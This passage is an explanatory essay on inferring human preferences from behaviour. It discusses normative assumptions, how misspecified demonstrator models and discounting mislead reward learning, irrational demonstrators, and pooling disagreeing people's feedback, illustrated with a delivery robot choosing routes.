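One objection to the third step is that a reasonable explanation can be very complex and still be the simplest available, because human behaviour is itself complex. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might work by representing her goals and how she plans. The habit explanation would then be slightly longer, since it would contain that program plus a few extra lines. The argument also seems to prove too much, since one can likewise replace the laws of physics with a bare list of everything that happens, yet simplicity still seems to lead physicists to the laws.

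Physicists, however, mainly need to predict what will happen, and they can test their laws by experiment. The explanations of the owner's behaviour all make the same predictions, so a robot that predicted her perfectly would still have to decide which of her choices were mistakes. Even if the reasonable explanation is the shortest, it differs from its reverse by only a few symbols, which gives the robot little basis for deciding whether she hates wheel marks or loves them.

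Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. To do this, people must share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, beliefs about goals and rationality that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. One such assumption is Boltzmann-rational choice, under which people choose better options more often. This assumption rules out the perverse owner.

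It is uncertain how many such assumptions a robot would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples are enough, such as "anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". Once an algorithm has a rough model of what a preference is, it can learn more from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too similar for this to work. Armstrong argues that anchoring closely resembles an ordinary taste, so the labels may not generalize to new cases. A more intelligent algorithm would not help, because the categories are poorly separated.

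In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the owner crosses the rug whenever she is in a hurry but presses "bad" when the robot does the same, the difference may reveal a bias in either her actions or her feedback. The robot still needs an assumption to decide which is biased, though perhaps a weaker one than it would need if it had only her actions.

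### How wrong the model can be

Every method needs some model of the person, so it matters how wrong that model can be before the learned reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate compare the three standard models of a demonstrator: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Assuming unlimited data, they ask whether the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

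The optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more by the weaker standard. The learned reward has the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who sometimes takes each action and takes the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of her other choices. By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong $\beta$, and the maximum-causal-entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness.

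Suppose an owner with $w = 3$ takes B on 60% of her trips, C on 30% and A on 10%, because she overestimates the length of route A. A Boltzmann learner with a flexible enough reward will correctly infer that B is best. But it will also infer that C is better than A, so the robot will take the long way round when a trolley blocks B.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate find the result for discounting surprising, because programmers tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose the owner has $w = 1$. Without discounting, route A has a return of $-4$ and B a return of $-5$, so A is better. But if she plans with $\gamma = 0.5$, the rug at the start of route A counts for more than the extra steps at the end of B. The discounted returns are $-2.75$ for A and about $-1.94$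 for B, so she takes B. A robot that assumes she doesn't discount will infer that $w$ is at least 2, so it will take B too.

These results concern exact agreement between the learned and the true reward. A slightly wrong discount factor may well lead to only a slightly wrong ranking of policies, but the paper leaves this open. Restricting the possible rewards can also remove the problem. For example, if only one transition in the task has a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

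### Biases that reveal more

A robot that knew the owner was short-sighted could correct for it, and might even learn more from her than from a perfect planner. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this with simulated people, creating eight kinds of irrationality by changing parts of the equation that a perfect planner would solve. Some planned only a few steps ahead, for example, while others overestimated the chance of good outcomes or their control over random events.

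In one test, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the robot had to infer which of four rewards the driver had. The rewards gave different weights to speed. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward. Drivers who planned 3 or 5 steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The table shows results for a robot that knew how far ahead the driver planned. Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives a log loss of 1.39.

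| Steps planned ahead | Log loss for the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 1.38 |

The robot learned almost nothing from the far-sighted driver. Twenty small random tasks with 64 possible rewards each gave similar results. At its most informative setting, every kind of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses led to better inference than perfect rationality did. Many other settings made inference worse, so irrationality doesn't automatically make a person more informative.

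The benefit also depends on the robot having the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues treated all these people as Boltzmann-rational, the robot's inferences were sometimes worse than if it had kept its prior. In a grid task, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because she could not see the larger one further away. Using the Boltzmann model, the robot inferred that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

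A rough model of a person's irrationality was often good enough. Knowing the kind of irrationality but not its strength usually gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so did a model that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But each simulated person had a single, precisely defined bias, whereas real people have several at once, some still undiscovered. Rohin Shah and colleagues had earlier tried to learn biases from data but gained very little, which they attributed to their unreliable neural-network planner.

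### When people disagree

Another difficulty is that a single reward fitted to several people's answers may describe none of them, even if each person is consistent. Suppose two people share the delivery robot. One doesn't mind wheel marks ($w = 0$) and the other hates them ($w = 10$). Both have $\beta = 1$ and answer equally many questions. The first chooses B over A 12% of the time and the second almost always, so 56% of all answers favour B. Fitting one reward to the pooled answers gives $w \approx 2.2$, a mild dislike of the marks that neither person has.

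If a trolley blocks B, the robot will take route A, even though the average of the two values of $w$ is 5, which favours C. The pooled estimate is much lower than this average because a person can't choose B more than 100% of the time, so most of the second person's strong dislike doesn't show in the answers. Whether to average people's dislikes at all is a separate question, since averaging assumes that their rewards are on a common scale.

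Asking about a second pair of options can reveal a problem with pooling the answers. If the robot asks about A and C, 49% of the answers favour A, which suggests $w \approx 4.0$. No single $w$ fits both these answers and the ones about A and B. A robot that asks only about A and B would mistake a sharp disagreement for near-indifference shared by everyone. Recording who gave each answer would reveal the disagreement directly.

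Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse what an agent can achieve with several unreliable sources, which may be people or reward models. In each of $K$ episodes, $M$ sources compare the agent's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the agent's trajectory with a certain probability, and each source's probability may differ from this. The differences for any one source add up to at most $\omega$ over all episodes. The agent's loss in an episode is how much less likely the ideal judge is to prefer its policy's trajectory than the best policy's. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the total losses are

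$$\text{their algorithm: } \sqrt{K/M} + \omega, \qquad \text{simple pooling, in bad cases: } \omega\sqrt{K}$$

With 10,000 episodes, 25 sources and $\omega = 50$, the formulas give 70 and 5,000. Using 100 sources lowers the first figure only to 60, because more sources average out random noise but not a bias they share. Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on $\omega$. Simple pooling does so badly because it allows only for random noise, so it can treat a biased estimate as reliable and keep acting on it. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that are still uncertain, which keeps the bias from building up.

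The paper has no experiments, and its guarantee suits occasional errors better than lasting disagreement. Suppose the ideal judge has $w = 5$, the reference policy takes route A and the robot takes B. The person who doesn't mind the marks then differs from the ideal judge by 0.83 in every comparison. Over 10,000 episodes the differences add up to about 8,300. The largest possible loss is 10,000, so the guarantee is almost useless here.

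It also treats every departure from the ideal judge as an error. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car's passengers may care most about comfort or arriving on time and its engineers about safety, and neither group is mistaken. Shi and colleagues point to other research that treats such differences as several valid objectives, for instance by training a separate policy for each user or by maximising the satisfaction of the worst-off group. With the trolley in place, a robot that maximised the lower of the two returns would take route C, which gives both people $-7$, instead of A, which gives one $-3$ and the other $-13$.
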